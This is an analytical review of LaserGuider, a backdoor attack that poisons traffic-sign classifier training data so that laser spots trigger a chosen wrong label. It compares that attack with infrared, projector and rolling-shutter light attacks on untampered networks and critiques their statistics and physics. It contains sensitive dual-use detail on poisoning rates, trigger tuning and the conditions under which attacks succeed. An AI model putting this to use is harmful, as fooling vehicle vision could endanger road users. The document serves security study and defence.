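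This supports Xu and colleagues' explanation, but the choice of test photographs may have exaggerated the effect on signs. While collecting LaserMark, the team avoided shining the laser where it would affect legibility, such as on black text. Many signs have their number or symbol in the middle, so the real spots may have been mostly off-centre. That would have put networks trained on centred spots at a disadvantage they might not have had with different photographs.

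Xu and colleagues considered only the centre and random positions for the drawn spots. In the more recent *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), the attacker computes a heatmap of the image regions to which the network is most sensitive and places a drawn patch of mud there. Placing the spots this way might strengthen the link between spot and label, but it would also concentrate them in a few places, which might bring back the dependence on position that random placement removes.

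### Why a middling size works best

As K increases and the drawn spot shrinks, the attack success rate generally rises and then falls. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network may fail to detect a very small spot, whereas a very large one covers important parts of the sign and makes it look like a different sign. The red and green spots also worked best at moderate opacity, for which Xu and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

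A simpler explanation may be that the best K is the one at which the drawn spots look most like the photographed ones. The search changes only the spots in the training images, while the photographs used for scoring stay the same. When taking those photographs, one of the researchers adjusted the laser until the spot had a "reasonable size" on the sign. A network trained on discs that cover most of the sign, or on specks, has learned to respond to something that looks quite unlike those real spots. If so, K = 6 would not be the best value for laser spots in general, and testing with larger real spots would probably give a lower K.

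Li and colleagues also found that the attack's success rate fell sharply when they made the grey pixels of their trigger darker than in training, but changed little when they made them brighter. A network trained on faint laser spots might also respond to stronger ones, which would fit the low opacity chosen for red and green. It would not explain why blue did best at 59% opacity, and a grey square on tiny pictures is only loosely comparable to a laser spot on a sign.

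The effect of the highlight is harder to explain. It improved the red and green circles but not the blue rectangle, and Xu and colleagues attributed this to the difference in shape. However, when they tuned scale before location, the red and green circles did better without the highlight. Since their shape had not changed, the benefit of the highlight must also depend on the other settings, or be so small that random variation can reverse it.

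### What a one-at-a-time search can miss

The best value of each setting here depends on the others, so tuning them separately can miss the best combination. In the scale-first search, the team chose K for the red spot while every drawn spot was still at the centre, and the best value was 5. They then switched to random placement without retuning K. The search ended at 87.1%, although a combination with K = 6 and the highlight on would have reached 90.5%.

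The location-first search changes one setting at a time, so it could have missed a better combination. As an invented example, suppose that a smaller and more opaque red spot would reach 95%, but that making the spot only smaller or only more opaque lowers the rate. The search would try each change separately and reject both. Going through the four settings a second time would find some such combinations, but not this one. Testing a few dozen random combinations might find it.

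Xu and colleagues take the lower rates in the scale-first search as evidence that the order matters. This evidence is thin, because they tried only one of the 23 alternative orders and the rate for blue was the same in both. The drops for the other colors were also small. LaserMark has 235 photographs with red spots and 224 with green ones, so the drops of 3.4 points for red and 3.1 points for green correspond to about eight and seven photographs. Averaging five measurements from one training run smooths out some variation, but it does not show how much the result would change if they trained again from a different random start. The order probably matters much less than searching at all, which raised the success rate by more than 50 points.

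A related problem is that the team chose the settings using the same photographs on which they report the final success rates. When someone tries dozens of settings and keeps the best, part of the winning score is usually luck with that particular set of pictures. Luck cannot explain a rise from below 40% to above 90%, but it could easily explain a few percentage points. Testing the chosen settings on separate photographs, held back until the search was over, would have shown how much of the score was luck. The tests on GoogLeNet and ViT don't show this because they use the same photographs.

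The search also looks for a single relative size, opacity and highlight to use for all the drawn spots in a training set, so only their positions vary. Random sizes and opacities might help too, since random positions helped so much and Li and colleagues succeeded with randomly altered pictures. An attacker who varied all of these properties might not need the search or the laser photographs it depends on, but *LaserGuider* does not test this.

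### Drawn spots and photographed ones

Xu and colleagues also tested whether photographs of real laser spots would make better training material than drawings. They replaced between 10 and 50 of the drawn examples for each colour with photographs and trained the networks again. The attack success rate was consistently lower than with drawings alone, which is surprising because the attack has to work on real spots. In experiments with faces, Wenger and colleagues had found that drawn and real sunglasses worked about equally well.

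Their explanation is that drawings can imitate a wider range of real spots, because software can vary a drawing more easily than a person can vary a laser. This is plausible for position but less convincing for size and opacity, which the search had fixed at a single value for each colour. Photographs would, if anything, have added variety there. They made up at most 6% of the 806 altered images, so the experiment cannot show how a training set made entirely from photographs would perform. It does show that an attacker can leave photographs out of the training set, which avoids most of the fieldwork.

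## What was measured on photographs of real signs

Xu and colleagues tested their backdoored networks on their own photographs of street signs with real laser spots on them. After they tuned the spots used in training, ResNet-34 gave the attacker's label to more than 90% of the signs in each of three colours. This is a much better test of whether a backdoor works on physical signs than the one in *BadNets*, which tried its physical trigger in a single photograph. The rates on new signs would probably be lower, because the photographs are few and similar and the researchers had already used them to tune the attack.

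### The LaserMark photographs

No public collection of laser-lit signs existed, so Xu and colleagues made one, called LaserMark, and released it. On city streets in China, one person shone a laser pointer at a sign while another photographed it with an iPhone 12 mini from 5 to 30 metres away, at a height of 1.5 metres. They varied the angle and distance between the laser and the phone and took two to five pictures in each arrangement. They then cropped each picture so that the whole sign was centred and filled most of the frame.

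LaserMark contains 676 photographs of signs with a spot (235 red, 224 green and 217 blue) and 158 without one. Together they cover 32 sign classes, about half of the 66 that the networks learned.

The phone stood in for a car's camera only over the last part of an approach. A car at 50 km/h covers the distance from 30 metres to 5 in less than two seconds, whereas the Qualcomm system described earlier has to handle signs 200 metres away. The spots also favoured the attack, because the team adjusted their size for each sign and kept them off black lettering. Xu and colleagues say they "clean" the images but do not explain how. If they discarded pictures with poor spots, they probably discarded some failed attacks too.

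LaserMark barely affects the clean accuracy figures. Xu and colleagues added their 158 phone photographs without spots to 7,969 test crops from TT100K, so misclassifying all 158 would lower clean accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The published figures therefore show that the backdoor did little harm on street-view images, but not how well the network classified the phone photographs.

### Success rates on four networks

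Before tuning, the attack success rate on ResNet-34 was below 40% for every colour. Xu and colleagues tuned the settings on ResNet-34, then used the same settings to train three other networks. The table shows the rates after tuning for all four.

| Spot | Photographs | ResNet-34 | GoogLeNet | YOLOv8 | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red circle | 235 | 90.5% | 85.3% | 83.2% | 70.7% |
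| Green circle | 224 | 93.2% | 88.8% | 88.2% | 90.3% |
| Blue rectangle | 217 | 95.3% | 89.8% | 96.5% | 99.5% |

Blue did best on all four networks and red did worst. The experiment cannot separate the effect of colour from other causes, because the blue spot was also a rectangle and its drawn version was larger and more opaque than the others. Testing the three colours with the same shape and size would have separated them. If colour does matter, the reason may be that many road signs already have red borders.

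The ResNet-34 networks with tuned backdoors had clean accuracies of 95.9% (red), 96.3% (green) and 96.0% (blue), against 96.8% for a network trained on clean data. The largest gap, for red, is about 73 of the 8,127 test images. A developer who downloaded the poisoned dataset would be unlikely to notice this gap, because they would have no clean version of the dataset for comparison.

YOLOv8 is best known as a detector, but this result also comes from cropped signs, not whole street scenes.

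### Two colours in one network

The next table compares networks trained with one colour of spot and the networks that contained both a red and a green backdoor.

| Spots in training | Clean accuracy | Red-lit signs read as "stop and yield" | Green-lit signs read as "stop and yield" | Green-lit signs read as speed limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red only | 96.8% | 90.5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Green only | 96.4% | 2% | 93.2% | 1.0% |
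| Both, same label | 96.0% | 85.6% | 89.2% | – |
| Both, different labels | 95.0% | 80.3% | – | 84.9% |

The networks responded to the laser colour used in training, but the rates for the colour missing from training were low. This difference helps to rule out the possibility that the main result came from networks giving the target label to any bright spot, or to any picture unlike their training data. Either behaviour would have produced the target label for both colours, since all the laser photographs came from a phone, while the training images came from street-view cameras.

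Xu and colleagues attribute the lower success for red in the version with different labels to the smaller number of altered images, since each colour had a poisoning rate of 2.5% instead of 5%. This can explain only part of the drop, because success was 5.3 points higher for red and 4.3 points higher for green when both colours shared a label at the same poisoning rate. The rest may arise because the network has to tell the colours apart. When the colours share a label, a network that mistakes a red spot for a green one still gives the attacker's chosen label. However, the differences amount to only about 12 red and 10 green photographs and might change with retraining.

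The clean accuracy of 96.8% for the red backdoor in this table conflicts with the 95.9% that Xu and colleagues give for the tuned red attack elsewhere. They do not explain the discrepancy. It hardly affects the case for the attack, but it changes how much clean accuracy is lost by adding a second colour. The network with two colours and one label lost 0.8 points if measured from 96.8%, but nothing if measured from 95.9%.

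### Why real photographs may have lowered success

Xu and colleagues attribute the drop in success with real training photographs to the wider variety of drawings, but their method of comparison could also have produced it. The training set with only drawings had the highest score in the parameter search, so that score probably included some luck. The sets with photographs went through no search of their own. Even if the photographs made no difference, those sets would tend to score slightly lower, and they would do so consistently because each was compared with the same top score. Training the drawings-only network several more times, from different random starts, would show how much of the drop this explains.

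The photographs may also have been too similar. A network learns less from several pictures of one sign taken from nearly the same place than from the same number of drawings on different signs.

Studies of other trigger objects give little reason to avoid planting backdoors with real photographs. Wenger and colleagues used such photographs to plant backdoors that sunglasses and other worn objects triggered almost every time. *DETOUR* uses images of a real mug from many viewpoints so that the detector learns to respond to it from any side. An attacker with many varied photographs of laser spots might do as well with them as with drawings, or better.

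### When drawn triggers carry over to real scenes

The laser attack works only if a network trained on drawn laser spots also responds to real laser light. Whether a network trained on drawn triggers responds to real ones seems to depend partly on whether it is a classifier or a detector.

*Just Rotate it* (2022) reported a similar result for sign classifiers, using the angle of the sign itself as the trigger. The poisoned training images were ordinary pictures rotated in software. The researchers then turned a real stop sign to the same angles and took 30 photographs at each. The attack generally succeeded about as often on these photographs as on digital images, even though software rotates the background along with the sign and turning a real sign does not. But at 15 degrees, the smallest angle they discuss, the success rate fell by roughly 15 to 40%. They suspect that outdoor conditions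 interfere with such a slight rotation.

*On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of several detectors on videos of signs and vehicles with real trigger objects, filmed from moving cars and from drones. Poisoning the training data with digital triggers did not produce effective attacks in these videos, although the same approach works on classifiers.

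Doan and colleagues therefore developed another poisoning method, MORPHING, which inserts objects with triggers into empty parts of the training scenes, using a separate collection of images that includes real triggers. Videos on their project page show a detector classifying stop, give-way, keep-left and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs when the trigger is present.

This is consistent with the laser results, because Xu and colleagues tested only cropped signs. The 90% rates may not hold for a detector searching a street scene.

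A later retest makes the evidence on detectors less clear. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors on street images in which some signs had a blue square drawn on them and a false label. They then tested the detectors on Doan and colleagues' published collection of real signs with real triggers. The table gives their results for BadDet, an older attack that only alters the training data, when the trigger was in the same position on the sign in training and testing.

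| Detector | Target label reported, drawn trigger | Target label reported, real trigger | True label still reported, real trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCOS | 93.3% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7% | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| DINO | 94.1% | 79.8% | 22.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 96.6% | 82.1% | 21.8% |

The drawn triggers carried over fairly well to real ones in this test. Success was about 14 points lower with real triggers than with drawn ones on three of the detectors, and hardly lower on Faster R-CNN. BadDet did better than MORPHING on all four detectors.

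The last column shows why these rates overstate the attack. A detector can draw two boxes around the same sign and give each a different label. Faster R-CNN reported the attacker's label for 94% of the signs with a real trigger, but it also reported the true label for 99% of them. A car's response to two conflicting labels would depend on the rest of its software. The laser results do not have this problem because they come from a classifier, which outputs only one label, but a detector with a laser backdoor might have it.

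The two studies may disagree partly because they counted success differently. Dunnett and colleagues also sorted the signs into broad categories, which may have made the task easier. They found it much harder to make a detector miss a sign altogether. Attacks that altered only the training data caused detectors to miss between 0.5% and 70% of the real signs, depending on the attack and the detector.

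The size of the drawn trigger is another possible reason for failure. Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, attribute most of the low success in real scenes to triggers of a fixed size. A real trigger looks smaller as the camera moves away, but the detector was trained on only one size. They scale each drawn trigger to the object it is on. LaserGuider's scale setting also makes the spot a fixed fraction of the sign, which may be one reason its drawings worked on photographs taken from different distances.

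### Why some lit signs did not get the target label

The tuned attack on ResNet-34 failed on roughly 22 red, 15 green and 10 blue photographs. Xu and colleagues found two main causes but do not report how many failures each explains.

Some spots made the sign look like a different sign. In one example, an overexposed blue spot resembles the slanted arrow on a "motor vehicle lane" sign, and the network gave the photograph that label. This counts as a failed attack because the attacker wanted "stop and yield", but the sign was still misread. The attack success rate is therefore a lower limit on how often the network misread signs in any way. A network without a backdoor might make the same mistake, since the spot looks like an arrow.

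Other spots were too bright or too dim, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the network did not detect them. Their pictures fit this explanation, but they did not test it, for example by gradually dimming the spot in a photograph where the attack worked and recording when the label changed.

The dim spots are also evidence against *LaserGuider*'s claim that laser triggers keep working in intense light, rain and fog. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that strong daylight makes a spot look more transparent. They give no results by weather or time of day, so the claim remains untested.

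### How precise the success rates are

A success rate from a few hundred photographs would change somewhat if the team photographed other signs. For the red spot, the usual estimate of this uncertainty is:

standard error = √(0.905 × 0.095 / 235) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

About 95% of such samples would give a rate within two standard errors of the true rate, so the range is roughly 87 to 94% for red, 90 to 96% for green and 92 to 98% for blue. These ranges overlap, so the differences between colours on ResNet-34 may be random, but the 20-point gap for red between ResNet-34 and ViT is too large to be due to chance.

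The formula assumes that each photograph is an independent test, but the photographs in LaserMark are not independent. If the backdoor works on one picture of a sign, it will probably work on another taken moments later from the same place. Suppose the team took four pictures in each arrangement and the backdoor always worked on all four or on none. The 235 red photographs would then contain only as much information as 59 independent ones, and the range would widen to between 83 and 98%. The real effect of the repeated shots is probably smaller, but different arrangements often show the same sign, which widens the range further. Xu and colleagues report the number of sign classes but not the number of individual signs, so a proper calculation would need the dataset.

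Xu and colleagues tuned and tested on the same photographs, which mostly pushes the measured rate up, whereas sampling error can push it either way. If five settings were equally good and random variation moved their measured rates by about 2 points in either direction, the highest of the five would on average be 2.3 points above the true rate. The search compared up to 17 values for a single setting, so a bias of a few points is quite likely.

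A second bias may be larger, since the published rates measure how well the attack did on the same photographs used to prepare it. The search adapted the drawings to three laser pointers, one phone, and spot sizes that one team considered reasonable. An attacker would also tune on their own photographs, but would then have to fool a car with a different camera, on different signs.

LaserMark's results for GoogLeNet and ViT give a rough idea of how well the attack works without most of the tuning. The only change from the starting values was random placement, which is an obvious choice even for an attacker with no laser photographs. The six success rates on these networks ranged from 62% to 88% and averaged 75%, which would still be a serious backdoor.

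Holding back some photographs for the final test would have removed any advantage due to luck, but only if the team had kept all photographs of each sign in the same half. A random split would put nearly identical pictures of the same sign in both halves.

### What the photographs leave untested

Xu and colleagues report that a clean network gave the target label to none of the laser-lit signs, but not how many of those signs it read correctly. This is the most useful missing result, and they could have measured it with the network and photographs they already had. In *Adversarial Laser Spot*, Hu, Wang and colleagues use laser spots to fool networks that have no backdoor, so the clean network probably misread some of the lit signs. If it misread 5% of them, nearly all the errors in the main experiment would come from the backdoor. If it misread 50%, an attacker who only wanted to cause errors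 could achieve a good part of the effect without poisoning any training data, and the backdoor would mainly add control over which wrong label appears.

They also did not test whether ordinary lights set off the backdoor. Brake lights, traffic signals and shop signs can all cast coloured light on a road sign at night, and a network trained on faint red circles in random places might respond to some of it. This could cause misreadings without an attacker, or lead a developer to discover the backdoor. The high clean accuracy suggests that nothing common in the TT100K test images activates it, but few of those images may show signs with coloured light on them.

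All the photographs are stills from a phone. A moving car adds blur and vibration, its camera records colour and brightness differently, and its software may compare several frames before it accepts a label. The person with the laser would also have to keep the spot on the sign as the car approached. Doan and colleagues' videos show that attached triggers can be tested from moving cars. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) studied clothes that hide a person from a detector, using about 11,800 annotated images and video frames, fourteen times as many as LaserMark contains.

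Xu and colleagues published the work in June 2025 at ACNS, a conference on applied cryptography and network security. *FIGhost* cites it as earlier research on remote triggers, but there appears to be no published replication or later study that uses LaserMark. Because the photographs and code are public, other researchers could run the clean-network test and divide the photographs by sign without further fieldwork. Testing the attack on a vehicle's camera would require new photographs.

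## How projected light looks to a camera, and attacks that need no backdoor

A laser spot can activate a backdoor only if it appears in the camera image roughly as it did in the training images. Its appearance depends on daylight, the camera's exposure, the sign's reflective surface and the angle of view, and an attacker controls few of these. The same factors limit attacks that use light to fool networks nobody has tampered with. Most of the available measurements come from those attacks, and comparing them with backdoor attacks shows how much an attacker gains by planting a backdoor first.

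### Spot size and daylight

A laser beam widens slowly, which is an advantage over a lamp. If it spreads by one milliradian, a plausible figure for a small laser, the spot grows by a millimetre for every metre the beam travels, or 3 centimetres over 30 metres. Xu and colleagues lit their signs from more than 30 metres away. But doubling the spot's width spreads the same light over four times the area, which cuts its brightness to a quarter. In the drawn training images, size and opacity are independent settings, so some combinations may not match anything a given laser can produce.

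How well the spot stands out also depends on the other light falling on the sign:

brightness of spot relative to its surroundings = 1 + (laser light / ambient light)

Illuminance, the amount of light reaching a surface, is measured in lux. Suppose a laser adds 1,000 lux to a patch of the sign. At dusk, with 500 lux of ambient light, the patch is three times as bright as the area around it. Under a cloudy midday sky of 10,000 lux it is 10% brighter, and in direct sun of 100,000 lux only 1% brighter. A coloured laser stands out somewhat more, because most of its light goes into one of the camera's three colour channels.

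The clearest measurements of this effect come from Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, which appeared in 2026. They photographed signs with and without an infrared lamp, in ambient light of 100 to 6,000 lux, and fitted a simple model to the results:

channel with lamp = channel without lamp + ρ × red channel without lamp

Each colour channel has its own ρ, which shrinks as ambient light increases because the lamp's output stays the same. The team then used the model to simulate patterns of infrared light on signs and searched for ones that fooled a network. The first three columns of results are for a classifier of German signs, and the last is for a YOLOv8 detector.

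| Ambient light (lux) | Speed limit read as the lowest limit | Stop sign read as a speed limit | Any wrong label | Sign missed by detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 96.1% | 76.4% | 95.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 95.6% | 73.4% | 94.9% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 92.5% | 69.2% | 93.6% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 81.4% | 57.2% | 89.0% | 99.2% |
| 4,000 | 41.1% | 15.1% | 67.9% | 95.4% |
| 5,000 | 4.7% | 1.3% | 28.6% | 84.5% |

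As ambient light gets stronger, the attacker loses control over the label well before losing the ability to cause errors. A stronger lamp would change the light level at which this happens. The simulation may slightly underestimate the attack, which succeeded every time on real infrared photographs but 88 to 94% of the time on simulated ones. But 5,000 lux is dimmer than many cloudy days, and the team's physical tests went no higher than about 1,100 lux.

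### The claim about strong light, rain and fog

Xu and colleagues attribute the laser's supposed resistance to bright light, rain and fog to its "formidable penetrating power". Their photographs do not test this explanation, and physics gives it little support. A laser can put more light on a small patch than a lamp can, so it should remain visible in stronger daylight, but the ratio above also applies to lasers.

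Fog scatters laser light much as it scatters other light of the same colour. A standard approximation for the share that gets through is:

share reaching the sign = e^(−3 × distance / visibility)

In dense fog with 50 metres of visibility, about 17% of the beam reaches a sign 30 metres away, compared with 91% when visibility is a kilometre. Fog also weakens the light travelling from the sign to the camera, which obscures both the sign and the spot, so the network may fail to read the sign at all. The scattered light also makes the beam visible from the side, which is another drawback for the attacker. Ordinary rain removes less light than dense fog, but a wet sign reflects more like a mirror and may send less of the spot's light towards the car.

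### Exposure and lost colour

A camera pixel has a maximum value, usually 255 in each of the red, green and blue channels. Once a channel reaches its maximum, more light doesn't change its value, an effect called saturation. If the camera records a white part of a sign as 180 in all three channels, a moderate red laser might add 60 to the red channel and almost nothing to the others, which gives a pink spot. A much stronger laser might add 2,000 to red and, because the channels' filters overlap, 90 each to green and blue. All three channels would then reach 255, so the middle of the spot would be white and only its edge would look red.

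Networks trained on red spots rarely responded to green ones, so the backdoor depends on colour. A spot that saturates the camera sensor could lose some of that colour difference. Brightening the middle of the drawn spots may have helped the red and green triggers because it imitates saturation, but the benefit was inconsistent.

A camera adjusts its exposure to the whole scene, so the same light can look quite different at noon and at night. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) put a spinning infrared display in front of signs and found that its glare was stronger at night because the camera compensated for the darkness. The display draws a circle with a rotating row of lights, and the camera captures the whole circle only if the exposure lasts for at least one full rotation. With an exposure of 1/30 of a second, 30 rotations per second are enough. In daylight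 an exposure might last 1/1,000 of a second, which would require 1,000 rotations per second. Kühr and colleagues therefore rule out bright daylight for their attack, but a steady laser spot does not have this limitation.

### Reflective signs and viewing angle

Most road signs have a retroreflective surface, which sends light back towards its source so that drivers can read the sign in their own headlights. Much of the light from a roadside laser therefore returns to the person holding it. A camera elsewhere receives mainly light scattered in other directions, so the spot may look much fainter from the car than from beside the laser. Xu and colleagues do not report success rates for different angles between the laser and the phone.

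Zimmer and colleagues tested ten infrared patterns from several camera positions. The patterns were meant to make a speed-limit sign read as the highest limit. All ten worked from most positions close to the sign, but only five worked from 5 metres away and 2.5 metres to the side, where the steeper angle weakened the reflection. At 1.5 metres to the side, all ten worked from 4 and 5 metres away, but only six worked from 8 metres, where the lamp's reflection became too prominent. These figures are rough because there were only ten patterns per position, but they show that moving the camera a few metres can considerably change how many patterns work.

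Headlights could wash out a projected pattern at night. The team found no significant effect in outdoor tests at 4 to 9 metres, and noted that European rules limit the light from a dipped headlamp on a sign at that height to about 22 lux at 9 metres. The result may not hold further away. For a camera 0.7 metres above the headlamps, the angle between the headlamp beam and the line of sight to the sign is more than 4 degrees at 9 metres, but less than 1 degree at 50 metres. Retroreflective surfaces return most of their light within a degree or two, so the sign would look brighter relative to its illumination at the longer distance.

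### Infrared light and camera filters

Silicon camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Many cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some car cameras are built without one so that they work better in the dark. All the infrared attacks depend on the filter being absent. Kühr and colleagues tested the same sensor with and without a filter. Two networks misread every image of the lit sign without the filter and read every image correctly with it.

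Visible laser light passes through such a filter, so the filter would not stop the attack in *LaserGuider*. The drawback for the attacker is that pedestrians and drivers can also see the spot.

### The first light attacks on untampered networks

The earlier attacks used visible light. In *Adversarial Laser Beam* (2021), Duan and colleagues searched for the colour, angle, width and brightness of a beam that would make an ordinary network misclassify an object. Their physical attack succeeded every time indoors and about 77% of the time outdoors. The beam crosses the picture as a coloured line, whereas LaserGuider uses a spot.

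Lovisotto and colleagues, in *SLAP*, also from 2021, used a projector to put a detailed colour pattern on a stop sign, which gives the attacker far more to adjust than a single beam. They reported success rates of up to 99%, but only in fairly dim surroundings. Zimmer and colleagues compared their infrared attack with *SLAP* in simulation at 120 lux and found the two about equally successful. They also found that *SLAP* needs a separate model of how projected colours look on each kind of sign, and that Lovisotto and colleagues had released one only for the stop sign.

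Two attacks from 2024 hid the light from people. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato and colleagues shone infrared lasers on signs and reported success rates of up to 100% indoors and at least 80.5% from a moving vehicle outdoors. The spots could make a network misclassify a sign, but the attacker had little control over which wrong label it produced. Zimmer and colleagues attribute this to a large spot having few adjustable properties.

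GhostStripe, by Guo and colleagues, uses lights that flicker too fast for people to notice. Most digital cameras have a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row. A flickering light is on for some rows and off for others, so the camera records stripes on the sign where a person sees steady light. The researchers timed the flicker to keep the stripes in place as the car moved, and reported a stable wrong label in up to 94% of frames.

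### A printed patch that a laser switches on

*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the rolling shutter, but with the laser pointed at the car's camera instead of the sign. The laser's pulses put a coloured stripe across the picture. A printed patch somewhere in the scene does nothing on its own but fools the network when the stripe covers it.

They designed the patch by minimising a loss with two main parts:

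patch loss = (failure to fool the network with the stripe) + (failure to stay harmless without it)

Further terms keep the colours printable and the patch reasonably natural-looking. The sum resembles the one used to plant a backdoor, but training a backdoor changes the network's weights, while this procedure adjusts the patch and the properties of the stripe and leaves the network unchanged.

Light entering a lens at an angle scatters inside it, and the team found that Gaussian noise imitated this scattering poorly. Instead, they averaged a series of frames with the laser on, subtracted the average with it off, and used the difference in their simulations. They photographed the laser against black cloth so that the pixels would not saturate. In digital tests, optimising the patch and stripe together raised the average success rate from 15.2% to 41.8%, and adding the realistic scattering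 raised it to 94.4%. This suggests that an attack can be much less effective when the simulated light differs from real light.

The best-known result is a 91.9% success rate, with the laser 50 metres from the car, for attacks that hide a real object or create a false one. The car was within 15 metres of the patch and moving at 5 km/h. The rate comes from the best run of 50 consecutive frames in a video of about 300. In attacks meant to make the YOLOv5 detector report a nonexistent object, success was 100% over the best 50 frames and 71.3% over the best 150.

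Another test counted every valid frame and is easier to interpret.

| Speed | Real object hidden | False object created | Object given another label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 km/h | 100% | 85.3% | 69.3% |
| 30 km/h | 92.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| 50 km/h | 84.0% | 52.0% | 32.0% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of keeping the laser on a moving camera. A sign stays still, so a backdoor attack that lights the sign should be easier to sustain as the car approaches, although nobody has tested one from a moving car.

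The attack kept working in ambient light of 119, 758 and 2,237 lux, with average success rates of 98.7% for hiding, 62.1% for creating and 50.4% for relabelling. A laser that shines directly into the lens does not have to outshine daylight on the surface of a sign. The beam's angle mattered more than ambient light. Success averaged 87.2% at 15 degrees off the camera's axis and 35.2% at 45 degrees.

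### Infrared patterns that choose the label

Zimmer and colleagues' infrared attack lets the attacker choose which wrong label the classifier assigns, which earlier infrared attacks could not do. An infrared lamp shines on the sign through a printed film, and the dark squares on the film leave matching patches of the sign unlit. Many small squares allow far more patterns than one large spot.

The attacker needs to see the probabilities that a network gives to each label but not its weights. For a chosen label, the search lowers this margin:

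margin = highest probability of any other label − probability of the chosen label

If the network gives "stop" 0.7 and "50 km/h" 0.2, the margin for "50 km/h" is 0.5, and the attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. The search starts with randomly placed squares, moves some of them, and keeps the change if the margin falls. It moves fewer squares as it goes on. For German signs in near darkness, the attack took an average of 28 queries to make the network read a speed limit sign as the highest speed limit, and 376 to make it read a stop sign as a speed limit.

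A pattern that works on one picture may fail when seen from a slightly different position, so for the physical tests the team lowered the average loss over many random changes of distance, angle, brightness and blur. To allow for misalignment, they also shifted the pattern by up to 5 pixels, about 2% of the image's 224-pixel width.

They made ten patterns for each kind of attack and tested them at about 1,000 lux. All of them worked indoors. Outdoors, nine of ten made the network classify a speed limit sign as a lower limit, eight of ten as a higher limit, and all ten made it classify a stop sign as a speed limit. Nine of the ten patterns for lowering a speed limit also worked with a second camera. When the team drove past the signs at 30 km/h, the network gave the chosen label in 84.5 to 98% of frames, depending on the attack.

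The main open question is whether an attacker needs access to the victim's network. The team argues that an attacker can prepare patterns on a substitute network, since 56 to 77% of patterns in its tests also fooled a network with a different architecture. But the team counted any wrong label as a success, so these figures do not measure how often a pattern would produce the attacker's chosen label on another network. The team also did not test a manufacturer's own software.

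### A spinning display in front of the sign

Kühr and colleagues sent infrared light straight from their display to the camera, without reflecting it off the sign. They first simulated the display at many points on the sign to find where it caused the most errors, then tested it on real signs at 5 to 20 metres. The results below are for a full circle of light on a stop sign, once at the recommended position and once over the letter S.

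| Network | Position | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Recommended | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | Over the S | 1.5% | 5.3% | 85.8% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small | Recommended | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small | Over the S | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 63.0% |

At close range, the result depended almost entirely on the light's position. Position mattered less at 20 metres, perhaps because the sign is then only a few pixels across and the glare blurs into more of it.

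The team tested other networks on the same pictures, twelve in all. Most misread the stop sign at 15 and 20 metres, but several read it correctly at 5 metres, and a larger ConvNeXt network was never wrong more than 22.5% of the time. With a smaller display on a speed-limit sign, viewed from a car moving at up to 10 km/h, seven networks misread between 23% and 98% of frames across five runs. When the display was spinning with its lights off, the networks made almost no errors in most tests, so the light, rather than the equipment itself, caused the misreadings.

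The attack does not control the resulting label. In the simulation, ResNet-50 most often classified the stop sign as "road work", but with the real display it usually classified it as "no vehicles". The difference probably comes from how the real camera recorded the sign's red.

In a visible-light version, the team varied the colour but kept the shape the same, which Xu and colleagues had not done. Blue, cyan and magenta circles on a stop sign caused errors in every frame at all four distances. A red circle of the same size caused none at 5 metres and almost none at 15. This fits the idea that red light changes a red sign the least, which could also help explain why red was the weakest laser trigger. However, green circles caused about as few errors as red ones here, while green laser spots worked rather well as triggers, so colour may affect a backdoored network differently.

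### What a backdoor adds

The table compares the three current attacks with the laser backdoor. Their success rates don't show which attack works best, because they come from different signs, cameras and ways of counting success.

| Attack | Where the light goes | Attacker chooses the label | What the attacker must tune | Result in physical tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues (backdoor) | Onto the sign | Yes | One drawn spot per colour, before training | 90.5–95.3% of still photographs |
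| Zimmer and colleagues | Onto the sign | Yes | A pattern for each sign and label | 80–100% of patterns outdoors, camera still |
| Liu and colleagues | Into the camera | Yes | A patch for each goal and camera | 32–100% of frames at 10–50 km/h |
| Kühr and colleagues | From a display in front of the sign | No | The display's position for each sign | 23–98% of frames at up to 10 km/h |

When *LaserGuider* first appeared in 2024, its clearest advantage over infrared laser spots seemed to be that the attacker could choose the label. That advantage is smaller now, because Zimmer's patterns can also produce a chosen label on a network without a backdoor. But a backdoor still allows a much simpler signal. An adversarial pattern has to push the network all the way to a particular answer, so the camera has to record the pattern's details. In a backdoored network, training has already tied the answer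 to the spot, so the light only has to be recognisable, and a plain circle is enough.

The same spot also works on different signs without separate preparation for each. An infrared pattern that makes a 100 km/h sign be classified as a 30 km/h sign is specific to that change, so the attacker needs another film for the next sign. Being able to reuse the spot is probably the backdoor's most certain advantage, because it follows directly from how the poisoned images are made.

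Because the trigger is placed randomly in training, a backdoor should also tolerate more variation in where the light lands. Zimmer's patterns allow for a shift of only about 2%, and the spinning display failed at close range when it was over the wrong letter. But the evidence for lasers is indirect, since Xu and colleagues did not measure success with the spot in the middle of a symbol, at the edge of the sign, or half off it.

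A backdoor attacker must first poison the right developer's training data, which is difficult. Attackers who don't use a backdoor can start with a car that is already on the road. They need a similar network to practise on, and for some attacks a similar camera, but these are much easier to get than a poisoned dataset inside a carmaker. A backdoor seems hard to justify for someone who only wants a sign misread and doesn't care how. It makes more sense for an attacker who already has influence over the data and wants a specific wrong label on many different signs.

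### Comparisons nobody has made directly

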